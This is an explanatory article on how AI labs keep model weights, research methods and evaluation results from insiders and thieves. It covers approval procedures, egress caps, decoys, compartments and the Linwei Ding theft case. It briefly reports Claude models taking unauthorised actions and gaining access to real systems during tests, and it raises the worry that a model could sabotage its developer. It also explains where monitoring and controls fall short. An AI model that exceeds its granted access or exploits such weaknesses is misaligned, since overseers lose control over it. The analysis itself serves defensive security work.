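# Information barriers inside AI labs: protecting model weights, dangerous research and evaluation results

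## What AI labs try to keep from their own staff and partners

An information barrier is a set of rules, system permissions and monitoring that keeps information held by one part of an organisation from the rest of it. Investment banks maintain them between the staff who work on clients' confidential deals and the staff who trade. AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, similarly try to keep a few things from most of their own employees and partners, because a thief, a hostile government or a careless colleague could cause harm with them.

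An information barrier applies to insiders, meaning anyone with legitimate access (employees, contractors and partners' employees), whereas much of computer security is about outsiders. The official notes to Britain's *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* list the components of a barrier as procedures, systems, management and physical separation. In a strict scheme, the barrier surrounds a compartment, a project or body of information open only to people named on a list.

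Banks are the obvious comparison because the law requires them to have information barriers, and regulators inspect those barriers and publish what they find. The requirement dates from 1988 in the United States, according to the legal publisher JD Supra, and the regulators include the SEC (2012), which polices American securities markets. Economists have also measured how much information leaks through the barriers.

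### Weights, research and test results

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The weights of a leading model at the time took up on the order of terabytes. This size makes them easier to protect, because moving that much data out of a network takes time and the lab can detect and limit large transfers.

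The staff who train a model and those who run it on servers work directly with its weights, but hardly anyone else needs to. A salesperson or a customer sends the model text and gets text back, and RAND noted that most uses do not require unrestricted read access to the weights. So a lab can let many people use a model while very few can copy it. OpenAI took this approach in October 2023. According to a company statement quoted by VentureBeat, it shared the weights of its unreleased models with no outsider except its partner Microsoft, and other outsiders used the models through an online interface.

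Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. RAND put the running cost at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process), so a thief avoids nearly all the cost of developing and running the model. The lab cannot undo the loss. By 2024 RAND had identified one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

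Research findings and methods are harder to keep secret, because people carry them in their heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel on the techniques that drive AI progress, points out that a few lines of pseudocode can be enough to convey one of these techniques. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

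More people need the methods, too. Researchers develop them, engineers build them into products and IT staff maintain the systems that store them. A lab that wants to confine a method therefore has to keep it from people who do closely related work. It also has to restrict software, because a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase might show an engineer material from a compartment the engineer isn't allowed to enter.

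Stolen weights are worth more than a stolen method at first, because they are a working model. After a year the method may be worth more, because it improves every model its new owner trains, provided the owner has the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique for training models on people's judgements of their answers. Someone who obtained it before publication would not have gained a working model, but could have made each later model more useful. Some methods lose their value within weeks because rivals find them independently.

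Dangerous-capability research finds or measures what a model can do to cause serious harm, such as breaking encryption or aiding weapons development. A leak may do the lab little commercial harm, but the research could be misused. The RAND report highlights cheap post-training techniques, which a small team could use to strengthen a model that anyone can download.

An evaluation result is the outcome of a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and it can often be stated in one sentence. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed one such set of results in a joint statement on Anthropic's website (2026). Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and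 the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

People who decide whether to release a model, set its safeguards or guard its weights need results like these, and a government may too. Someone building an unrelated product feature does not need them. A competent attacker who learned which system had the flaw would know where to look, and even the public version of the results confirms that a flaw exists. The same line of testing produced both methods and facts. The companies kept the methods to themselves and released a trimmed version of the facts, along with a call for everyone to replace older cryptography sooner.

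### How information gets out

Leaks can be accidental. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) recounts that in July 2025 a staff member of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Most accidental leaks are surely smaller. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about human channels, such as employees who reveal too much in casual conversation or conference talks, where technical controls are of little use.

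An outsider or an insider may steal a lab's secrets, and an outsider may also bribe, blackmail or plant an insider to do it. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and, according to Delaney and Acharya, stole information about how the company's researchers design their models. Staff discuss research in their messages, so a messaging system can contain research ideas even if the weights are on a guarded server.

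Someone who leaks to the press wants the public to know and cannot choose who reads the story. The damage depends on what the story reveals, since an article that names a breakable cipher helps an attacker a good deal, while one reporting that a lab ignored a failed safety test does not help an attacker at all.

An insider who goes to a regulator in good faith gives information to a small audience whose job is to judge it. A lab may still call this a breach of confidentiality, but in most cases that would be a mistake. Security specialists seem to agree, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put whistleblower protection in the same tier of basic measures as sharing research only with those who need it. The US government learned of the cryptography findings because two companies chose to report them. If they had not, an employee who told the same officials about them would have done the public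 a service.

### Why the number of insiders matters

Suppose that each of n people leaks a secret with probability p in a given year, independently of the others. One person keeps the secret with probability 1 − p. All n keep it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each insider has a probability p = 0.1% of leaking in a given year, a group of 50 will have at least one leak in about 5% of years, and a group of 1,000 in about 63%. The values of p below are illustrative.

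| People inside | p = 0.01% | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 200 | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |

When the risk is small, it grows almost in proportion to the number of people with access, so halving that number roughly halves the risk. The risk grows with time in the same way, and for 50 insiders at p = 0.1% it rises to about 22% over five years. To give 1,000 people access and still keep the yearly risk at 5%, a lab would need p to be about 0.005%, a twentieth of the 0.1% assumed here.

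Real values of p are hard to find. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) built a model around the same expression to estimate how long a large conspiracy could stay hidden, and estimated p from three secrets that insiders exposed. The estimate was about 0.0004% a year for both the US National Security Agency (NSA)'s PRISM surveillance programme and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated. It was about 0.02% a year for the FBI's unsound forensic methods. With 1,000 insiders, the chance of a leak in any given year would be roughly 22% at the FBI rate and well under 1% at the lower rate.

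Those estimates are meant to be low. Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA staff as parties to the PRISM secret, though far fewer can have known of it, and a smaller number would imply a higher leak rate per person. The model also covers only leaks that expose the whole secret, so it leaves out smaller ones such as a stray remark at a conference. But all three secrets came out, and including secrets that are still hidden would lower the average leak rate. The model is a good guide to how the risk of a leak changes as more people learn a secret, but it gives a poor estimate of the risk at any particular lab.

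The formula also simplifies by assuming that people leak independently. Members of one team may share a grievance or fall for the same fraudulent email, so that their leaks happen together. For a given p, this clustering makes a year with no leak more likely than the formula implies, but it also makes a bad year worse. In the extreme case, where either everyone leaks or no one does, the chance of a leak is p, however many people are on the list. The value of p also varies from person to person, and a few careless people can account for most of the total risk.

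Anyone who can copy the file can leak a model's weights, and a lab can reduce the number of such people in an afternoon by withdrawing permissions. The number who could leak a research idea hardly ever falls, because it includes everyone who has ever understood the idea, and people who change teams or leave for a competitor still remember it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list former employees among the risks that even the least capable adversary could exploit.

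Specialists disagree about how sharply labs should cut the number of people with authorised access to model weights. Some experts interviewed by RAND insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls drastically, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or not worth the drawbacks. RAND suggested easing this trade-off by giving people more limited ways to use the weights, through software that makes copying hard.

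### Two ways a barrier can fail

A barrier fails if it lets information out or keeps it from people who need it to judge a risk. The formula doesn't account for the second failure, so it rates a secret as safest when only one person knows it, even though nobody else can then catch that person's mistakes. Both failures can happen at once, as when a finding reaches a competitor through a careless chat but the lab's own safety staff never hear of it.

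The cases in Grimes show the harm the second failure can do. Between 1992 and 1997, Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about the FBI laboratory's methods, and they ignored the letters. The courts relying on the evidence did not have the letters, and innocent men spent decades in prison, which a lower p would only have prolonged.

Delaney and Acharya complain that labs use their most capable models internally for months before release, and that the public, policymakers and outside auditors cannot see the dangers during that time. They want more disclosure to government and stronger protection against theft. These goals are compatible as long as the disclosure goes to a few people who can keep it safe. Missing information can also cause problems inside a lab. A security team that does not know what a new model can do may guard it too lightly, and a manager may approve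 a release without having seen a test result that counted against it.

Information barriers cause less trouble in banks, where the ignorance they create is deliberate and mostly harmless. Under *SYSC 10.2 Chinese walls*, a rule of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority whose title uses an older name for information barriers, people are not treated as knowing what a barrier keeps from them. A trader who doesn't know about a client's merger can therefore trade with a clear conscience, but someone who must decide whether an AI model is safe doesn't benefit in this way from not knowing.

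Anthropic and OpenAI are moving up the replacement of their own vulnerable cryptography from several years out to the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. A hospital or payments company has to decide whether to move as quickly without the cryptography findings that the two labs had.

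## Controlling access to model weights

Anthropic has published enough about how it guards model weights for an outsider to follow one employee's request from beginning to end.

### A request for direct access

Researchers can do most work without direct access to the weights. For example, a researcher at Anthropic who wants to know how a new model answers chemistry questions could use an internal tool to ask them while the weights stay on the servers. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) still lists the controls it planned in October 2024, including research tools that work "without direct access to model weights". Good tools of this kind reduce the number of people who have a reason to request access to the weights.

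Some employees may need to handle the weights file itself, such as an engineer fixing the software that loads a model onto chips or a researcher studying the model's inner workings. Under the procedure in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the employee authenticates with a physical security key, gives a justification and waits for a second person to approve the request. This last step is multi-party authorisation, a rule that no one can access a protected asset without another person's approval. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

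The key is a small device that works only with the genuine login page, so an employee fooled by a fake page cannot give a thief the means to log in. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described other checks around the procedure. Only devices the company had approved and managed could log in to systems containing weights, and its systems rejected sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, even with valid credentials. Employees with privileged cloud access had to log in again every hour. Storage rules stopped anyone from saving weights outside the company's perimeter, and software searched central logs for unusual behaviour.

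Expiry matters because a hacker can exploit a permission for as long as it exists. Suppose 40 engineers each need the weights for two days a year. If their permissions are permanent, a hacker who takes over any of the 40 accounts on any day can reach the weights. If each permission lasts only the two days, the average number active at any time falls from 40 to about 0.2. The hacker could still request access from a stolen account, but would also need the employee's physical key and a colleague's approval.

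How much that approval adds depends on whether the colleague reads the request. If approvers accept 95% of requests without reading them, they can catch at most 5% of the bad ones. Anthropic has seen this problem with its coding tool, Claude Code, which usually shows employees any command that is not on their pre-approved list before running it. Anthropic judged this review weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant, probably because almost nothing that employees reviewed was malicious. Requests for weights are presumably rarer and get more thought. Still, the share of requests that approvers reject would be a better measure of the control than its design.

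An engineer might also get around the procedure by changing the software that enforces it. Anthropic therefore requires extra reviews and cryptographic signatures for some changes to the code repositories that contain weights and security infrastructure. In the same 2025 report, it listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as work still to do, so some people or systems must have been exempt from some of the rules.

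### Egress limits, allow-lists and decoys

Someone with approved access, or a hacker who has beaten the approval system, still has to get the file out of the building. An egress limit is a cap on how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. If a file has size S and the cap is r, the shortest time in which it can leave is

t = S / r

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte (10^12 bytes). Transferring it out at 1 megabyte (10^6 bytes) per second takes 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. The table compares the model with a 10-kilobyte text file, which is easily long enough to describe a research method.

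| Cap on outgoing data | 1-terabyte model | 10-kilobyte description of a method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kilobytes per second | 3.2 years | 1 second |
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | a hundredth of a second |
| 100 megabytes per second | 2.8 hours | under a millisecond |
| 1 gigabyte per second | 17 minutes | under a millisecond |

A bandwidth cap slows the theft of model weights, which gives a security team time to notice. It can't stop someone from leaking an idea, because an idea fits in an email. If the team needs a full day to detect and block a suspicious transfer, the cap for a one-terabyte model has to be below about 11.6 megabytes per second. It should be even lower in practice, because a thief can round the weights to half a byte each, which halves the transfer time but reduces the model's quality somewhat. A cap also doesn't prevent physical theft, since someone with access to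 the hardware could carry out a disk.

Selling access to a model makes it difficult for a lab to set a low cap on outgoing data. RAND pointed out that customers expect a model to be online all the time, which limits how far a lab can isolate it. A token of English text is about four bytes, so a lab that sold a trillion tokens a day would send out roughly 46 megabytes of text every second. At that rate, weights disguised as answers could leave in about six hours. A single cap on total traffic would therefore be nearly useless. The lab would need separate, much tighter caps on individual machines and routes, and some way to check that the outgoing data is text.

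In May 2025, Anthropic described its egress limits as preliminary and wrote that it expected "over time" to reach limits low enough to make undetected theft of the weights very difficult. This implies that they were not yet low enough. The company also found that setting the limits forced it to work out how data left its systems, which helped it detect other problems. It thought it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

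An allow-list lets employees' devices run only software that the company has approved in advance, so a malicious program fails to start, whether it came from an email attachment or a USB stick. This protects honest employees whose laptops hackers are trying to take over. It is much less useful against a dishonest employee, who can do plenty of damage with approved programs. Anthropic claimed only that its allow-list and monitoring software together block less sophisticated malware.

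Decoys are fake files that look valuable. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open them, so anyone who does is probably an intruder. In 2024 Anthropic planned to include fake model weights among its decoys, and by May 2025 it listed decoys among the measures it used to detect threats. Decoys work best against a stranger exploring the network, and less well against an engineer who loads the real weights every week and knows which file is real.

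### Permission to use a model without its safeguards

A lab can cut off someone who misuses a model through queries, so it can let people query a model much more freely than it lets them copy the weights, even if the model is unreleased. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) covered one such model, which Anthropic revealed in August 2026 and described as more capable than its Claude Mythos 5.

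Some staff also need to query models without the usual safeguards. Anthropic runs its public models alongside classifiers, which are separate AI models that read the questions and answers and block a narrow range of dangerous material. Someone testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon would learn little if a classifier blocked every answer.

Since October 2024, Anthropic has had looser safeguard requirements for its own staff than for the public. According to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, the stricter safeguards must withstand intensive attempts to break them before a model they cover goes on general release. For internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted outside users, access controls and monitoring are enough. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that its automatic screening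 for misuse such as bioweapons development was "deployed heavily but not universally on internal traffic".

The same report covered a version of Claude for national security customers that refuses fewer requests. Its users need at least a Secret clearance and must work on accredited government networks. Anthropic did not monitor how they used it, so the barrier consisted of vetting users and restricting the network.

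In the summer of 2026, Claude models took unauthorised actions online during tests run without safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Testers had deliberately switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, and a misconfigured test environment run by another organisation let the models reach the internet. In a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access. The testers were entitled to use the models in this way, so controls on copying weights would not have prevented the incidents.

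People can also gain unauthorized access to query a model while its weights remain secure. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them query models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without the classifiers that block biological material. Nobody took any weights, so a lab that reports only on the security of its weights would have had nothing to report.

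### RAND's security levels

In 2024, RAND offered labs a common scale of five security levels, one for each of five categories of attacker, sorted by skill and resources. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. They listed ways to steal weights and asked the experts how feasible each one was for each category of attacker. The resulting scores are rough averages of opinions that sometimes differed sharply.

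| Level | Attackers the lab can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state-level hacking organisations, in most of their routine operations |
| 5 | The best of those organisations, in most of their top-priority operations |

The scale ranks insiders with organised criminals, well above opportunists. The measures for level 3 include copy-resistant interfaces that let people use weights without being able to read them.

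Anthropic uses its own numbering, which is easy to confuse with RAND's. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard is meant to make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". When Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, it counted more than 100 security controls, and 5.2% of its employees did security or related work. In February 2026 Anthropic said ASL-3 protected against most non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders. On RAND's scale, that is about level 3 for criminals but below level 3 for insiders.

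Level 4 remains an aim for the industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with it for developers whose models could stand in for the rare experts needed to design new chemical or biological weapons, or could automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic recommends this for every leading developer but does not commit to doing it alone. It argues that if one careful company stopped to build stronger defences while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Version 2.2 had required protection against state-level thieves for any model that could dramatically speed up AI development, though a footnote let Anthropic consider lowering its requirements if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. The argument about competitors is reasonable, but a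 thief could misuse a model's stolen weights regardless of how secure other labs were.

### The insiders Anthropic left out

Anthropic narrowed the scope of ASL-3 on 14 May 2025, about a week before it announced that the standard was in force. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. After the change, it excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated ones.

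Anthropic defines a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill, as someone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access to them. A basic insider has neither. Sophisticated insiders therefore include the engineer who asks for the weights with a security key and a colleague's approval, and anyone else entitled to make the same request. The controls still apply to sophisticated insiders, but Anthropic does not claim that the controls would stop a determined thief among them.

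Anthropic gave two reasons, one for each of the dangers that ASL-3 addresses. The first danger is a model that helps people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic is concerned about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it thinks is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that reliably defeats its safeguards, than through theft. It believes the few employees who could steal the weights would not change the risk much. The second danger is a model that can do the work of a junior AI researcher. Here Anthropic worries mostly about the model sabotaging the company from within, which would not require anyone to steal the weights.

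The first reason is weaker than it looks, because an employee who stole the weights could post them online, giving large numbers of people a model without safeguards. A jailbreak is also easier to fix. Anthropic aims to strengthen its classifiers within days or weeks of discovering one, but nobody can recall published weights. Theft could therefore account for a good part of the expected harm even if it were much less likely than a jailbreak.

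The likelihood of insider theft depends on how many people count as sophisticated insiders, and Anthropic gave no number when it made the change. If each person had a 0.1% chance of stealing the weights in a given year, an illustrative rate, the yearly risk of theft would be about 5% with 50 insiders and about 39% with 500. Anthropic described the number of employees who might be capable of theft as "relatively small", which could mean either 50 or 500.

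The AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025), in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, objected within days that the excluded group could be a large fraction of the technical staff, because "systems that process model weights" might include any system that does more than query a model through a secure interface. If the group is large, the exclusion also weakens protection against outsiders, since a criminal gang can hack an employee and use that employee's access. Anthropic still promises to resist organised cybercrime, but it is hard to see how a lab could stop a criminal using an employee's access without also stopping most of what the employee could do alone. Multi-party authorisation helps against both insiders and hackers, provided the second person checks requests carefully.

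Greenblatt welcomed the new protections but complained that Anthropic had quietly weakened the standard at the last minute in order to meet it. "Quietly" is a little harsh, because the company recorded the change and its reasons in the policy's public changelog. However, it called the change a minor revision to a footnote, which was a poor description because the standard no longer had to stop anyone with access to the weights.

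The definition is also unclear in borderline cases. It could mean people with authorised access to weights, or anyone who can access the machines that run them. The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* applies this question to cloud providers' staff, arguing that weights are no safer than the computers that hold them.

In May 2025, Anthropic argued that the danger from sophisticated insiders did not warrant including them in the scope of ASL-3. By February 2026, it still excluded them, but because defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The two reasons are compatible, and Anthropic had already listed better defences against sophisticated insiders as future work when it launched ASL-3. The later explanation is more candid and gives a better idea of what a malicious engineer could do.

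Anthropic has since revised the policy several times. Version 3.3, of 26 May 2026, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, the rules for updates on individual models and some terminology, and by Anthropic's account changed nothing about insiders. Version 3.4 followed on 8 July. Its recommendations for the industry go much further than ASL-3 did. Anthropic thinks that once AI can automate the work of top research teams, a developer should be able to show that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not use it to cause a catastrophe. The restrictions should apply to the chief executive and the engineers with the most access, and cover internal tools that have fewer safeguards than the public product.

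Anthropic's firm plans are more modest. It intends to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It also intends to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. It would follow the stricter industry standard if it had such a model and clear evidence that no competitor was close behind. In a tight race, the standard might therefore not cover the people with the most access to the weights when the weights are most dangerous.

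The company must also recognise when it reaches that point. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's latest assessment, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently than before. Its models had reached the ceiling of its best task-based tests.

### Whether lab staff have stolen weights

By 2024, RAND had identified one or two leaks of leading models, in which the weights got out through people outside the company who had received them legitimately, not through theft by the developer's own staff. The absence of publicly known thefts by employees is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence that none have occurred.

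A theft becomes public only if the lab detects it and someone discloses it. Let π be the probability, before looking at the public record, that a theft has happened. Let d be the chance that the lab detects a theft, and r the chance that a detected theft becomes public. If the record shows nothing, the probability of a theft becomes

π(1 − dr) / (1 − πdr)

If the starting probability is 10% and d and r are both 50%, the updated estimate is about 7.7%, so the silence has hardly changed it. If d and r were both 90%, the estimate would fall to about 2%.

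There are reasons to think d is well below 90%. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the lab has to find the theft in its logs. According to The Next Web, Anthropic learned of the contractors' access to Mythos Preview from an outsider's tip, after the route had been open for several weeks, and then contained it within 90 minutes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a gap in the company's classifiers that went unnoticed for eleven months. Neither case involved weights, which Anthropic watches more closely, but both lasted far longer than the 11.6 days it takes to transfer a terabyte at 1 megabyte per second.

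The value of r is harder to guess. Anthropic disclosed both of those failures itself, which is to its credit. The theft of a flagship model would be much harder to admit, because customers, investors and governments would all ask how it happened. The thief might not reveal the theft either, since a government that had obtained the weights through an employee would do best to run the model on its own computers and keep the employee in place to steal the next model.

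## Confining dangerous research to a small team

A research method fits in an email, so limits on outgoing data do little to protect it. A lab has to control who learns the method, usually by putting the work in a compartment.

### How a compartment works

A compartment starts with a list of names and one person who decides who goes on it. Before a researcher joins, someone on the project briefs them on what is secret, which may include the fact that the project exists. The briefing also covers what to tell colleagues who ask about the work and whom to alert after an accidental disclosure. The researcher then signs a form confirming that they were briefed, so they can't later deny it.

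The project gets its own folders, code repository and chat channels, which only people on the list can open. Shared systems are harder to secure because a calendar entry, chat channel title or job name on the company's computing cluster can reveal that a project exists. An unfamiliar code name next to several thousand chips also suggests that the project is important. Members also need rules about conversation, such as discussing the work only in certain rooms and after checking that everyone present is on the list.

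When someone leaves the project, the lab withdraws their permissions, collects their notes and devices, and reminds them that the duty of secrecy continues. It should keep their name on record, because if the secret gets out years later, investigators will need to know everyone who ever learned it.

OpenAI calls this practice "information tenting". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which summarises a July 2025 Financial Times report, employees can work only on projects they have been specifically cleared for. One tent covered o1, code-named Strawberry, which was OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. Staff could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access, and the Financial Times reported that they had to check this before talking in shared office spaces. OpenAI also kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection.

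OpenAI denied that any one incident prompted these changes. But in the same newspaper report, a person close to its security team said OpenAI became much more rigorous after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* also summarises the report. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, or training one model on the answers of another. Tents don't prevent distillation, because anyone who uses the public product can collect its answers.

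Two much smaller organisations had published secrecy rules years earlier. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, announced that its research would be "nondisclosed by default", meaning that results would stay inside the institute unless someone decided to publish them. MIRI worried that its ideas might help others build powerful AI sooner. It also hoped that researchers would think more freely if they did not have to weigh the effects of publication each time. Two years later it reported that the main line of this research had largely failed. Outside critics, who had never seen the work, might have spotted the problems earlier.

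MIRI's researchers also kept secrets from one another. Jessica Taylor, a former employee, wrote in 2021 that the institute had told researchers not even to ask what their colleagues were working on, in case the question forced someone to reveal that a secret project existed. They could describe their work to an executive, who would put people with similar projects in touch. This is one person's account, but it describes a real weakness of strict secrecy, since one busy manager has to notice every useful connection between projects.

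Conjecture, an AI company in London, published a more graduated policy in July 2022, with three levels of secrecy. Only specific individuals could know about a secret project, people could share a private one within a defined group, and anyone could know about a public one. Each secret or private project had a document that listed who knew about it and what they could tell others. A lab with such documents can at least count the people who know each secret, which it needs to do before estimating the risk of a leak.

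A drawback of compartments is that they prevent many conversations between researchers. Sixty researchers who can all talk freely form 1,770 pairs. If the lab divides them into six compartments of ten, only 270 pairs, about 15% of the total, can still discuss their work. Most of the lost conversations would have been useless, but nobody can tell in advance which ones would have been useful.

### How research information has escaped

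Details of Strawberry reached the press despite the tent. In July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1, Reuters described the project's code name and aims, citing an internal document and an unnamed source. The story didn't explain how to reproduce the method, but it compared it with a published technique from Stanford, which would have been a useful hint for a rival. People close to the company later told the Financial Times about the tenting rules themselves.

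The New York Times first reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into an employee discussion forum at OpenAI in 2023. According to the newspaper, the intruder saw posts about new technology but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The company had told its staff and board in April 2023 and decided against a public announcement. If researchers had posted only in tents, meaning channels with a short list of readers, an intruder using one stolen account would have seen only that person's projects.

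The best-documented theft is that of Linwei Ding, an engineer who joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centres. The original indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (US Department of Justice, 2024), describes fairly strong controls. Google logged file transfers, and its software raised an alert if an employee logged in from one place while their badge opened a door in another. Google also limited sensitive material to employees whose work required it, but Ding's job entitled him to read the files he took.

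Prosecutors said that a Google engineer pasted text from Google files into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. He started on 21 May 2022 and had uploaded more than 500 files by May 2023. The files contained over 2,000 pages, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. They covered Google's custom AI chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and a network card for fast communication between machines. Google described him as a junior employee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024).

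During this period Ding was discussing a senior job at one Chinese startup and was founding another, without telling Google. On some days when he was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at his American office to make it look as if he was there.

Google caught an upload that Ding made on 2 December 2023. An investigator spoke to him within a week, and he said he wanted a record of his work. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and did not mention the earlier files. He resigned on 26 December. Google searched his network history only after learning, three days later, that he had pitched his company to investors in Beijing. It found uploads going back 19 months. The evidence was already in Google's logs when he signed the statement, but the company had not looked closely enough to find it.

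In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft counts stood, and each carried up to ten years in prison. Ding received one year minus one day, plus two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

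Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government sanctioned his company and four entities connected with the investment firm MiraclePlus. Voice of America's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) lists them. It is unclear how much harm Ding did. His lawyer argued that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026).

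Employees may also take files to a competitor. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that Li copied confidential material about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. xAI said it found the copying in its security logs within weeks. A judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

Most researchers who change employers take no files, but they remember which approaches failed, and that knowledge alone could save the new employer months of experiments. In the summer of 2025, Meta hired several OpenAI researchers who had worked on reasoning models. California, where most leading American labs have their headquarters, bans nearly all non-compete agreements, so a lab there can forbid departing researchers to disclose its secrets but can't stop them from working on the same problem for a rival.

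### AI assistants that search company files

An internal AI assistant can accidentally leak information between compartments. Software usually indexes the company's documents first. When an employee asks a question, it retrieves the most relevant passages and gives them to a model, which writes an answer. The indexing software often runs under an account that can read everything. If the retrieval step uses the same account, an employee who asks why the computing cluster is so busy this week might get a summary of a secret project. The employee would have broken no rule, and the log would contain only an innocent question.

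To avoid leaking restricted research, an internal AI assistant has to inherit each user's permissions. It should search only the documents that the user can open, so that the model never sees the rest. Giving the model all the documents and telling it to keep some secret is much weaker protection, because users can often coax text out of a model. The software should also check permissions each time someone asks a question. If it relies on last week's copy of the access list, someone who left the project yesterday can still get answers.

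Answers need permissions too. Suppose an answer draws on documents d₁ to dₖ, and R(d) is the set of people who may read document d. Only people who may read all of the documents should be able to read the answer:

R(answer) = R(d₁) ∩ R(d₂) ∩ … ∩ R(dₖ)

Software should let people read an AI assistant's output only if they can open every document the assistant used. Otherwise, if a manager who belongs to two tents asks for a summary of both projects and saves it in a folder that one team shares, that team can read about the other's work. In group chats, the assistant should use only documents that everyone in the chat can open. This makes the assistant least useful in large groups, where many people would like to use it.

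If a lab trains an assistant on its own documents, the permissions on those documents can't stop the assistant from revealing their contents to people without access. What the model learned is in its weights, and the lab can't reliably filter it for each user. The lab would have to leave secret projects out of the training data or give each project's team its own model.

### The 2026 cryptography findings

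Anthropic openly published its first results on breaking cryptography. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a faster attack on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview did most of the work, and each result cost roughly $100,000. Neither attack affected any system in use. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, gave the US government and industry partners advance copies, and then released the details. It also asked what researchers should do if a model found a flaw that attackers could exploit immediately.

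The question soon became practical. The table lists the main events that followed and who vouched for each.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| From summer | AI labs and the US government hold private talks about the labs' progress | Press report without named sources |
| October | Anthropic puts its cryptography research on hold | One unnamed source |
| November | Google's cryptography research comes to a near standstill | Unnamed sources |
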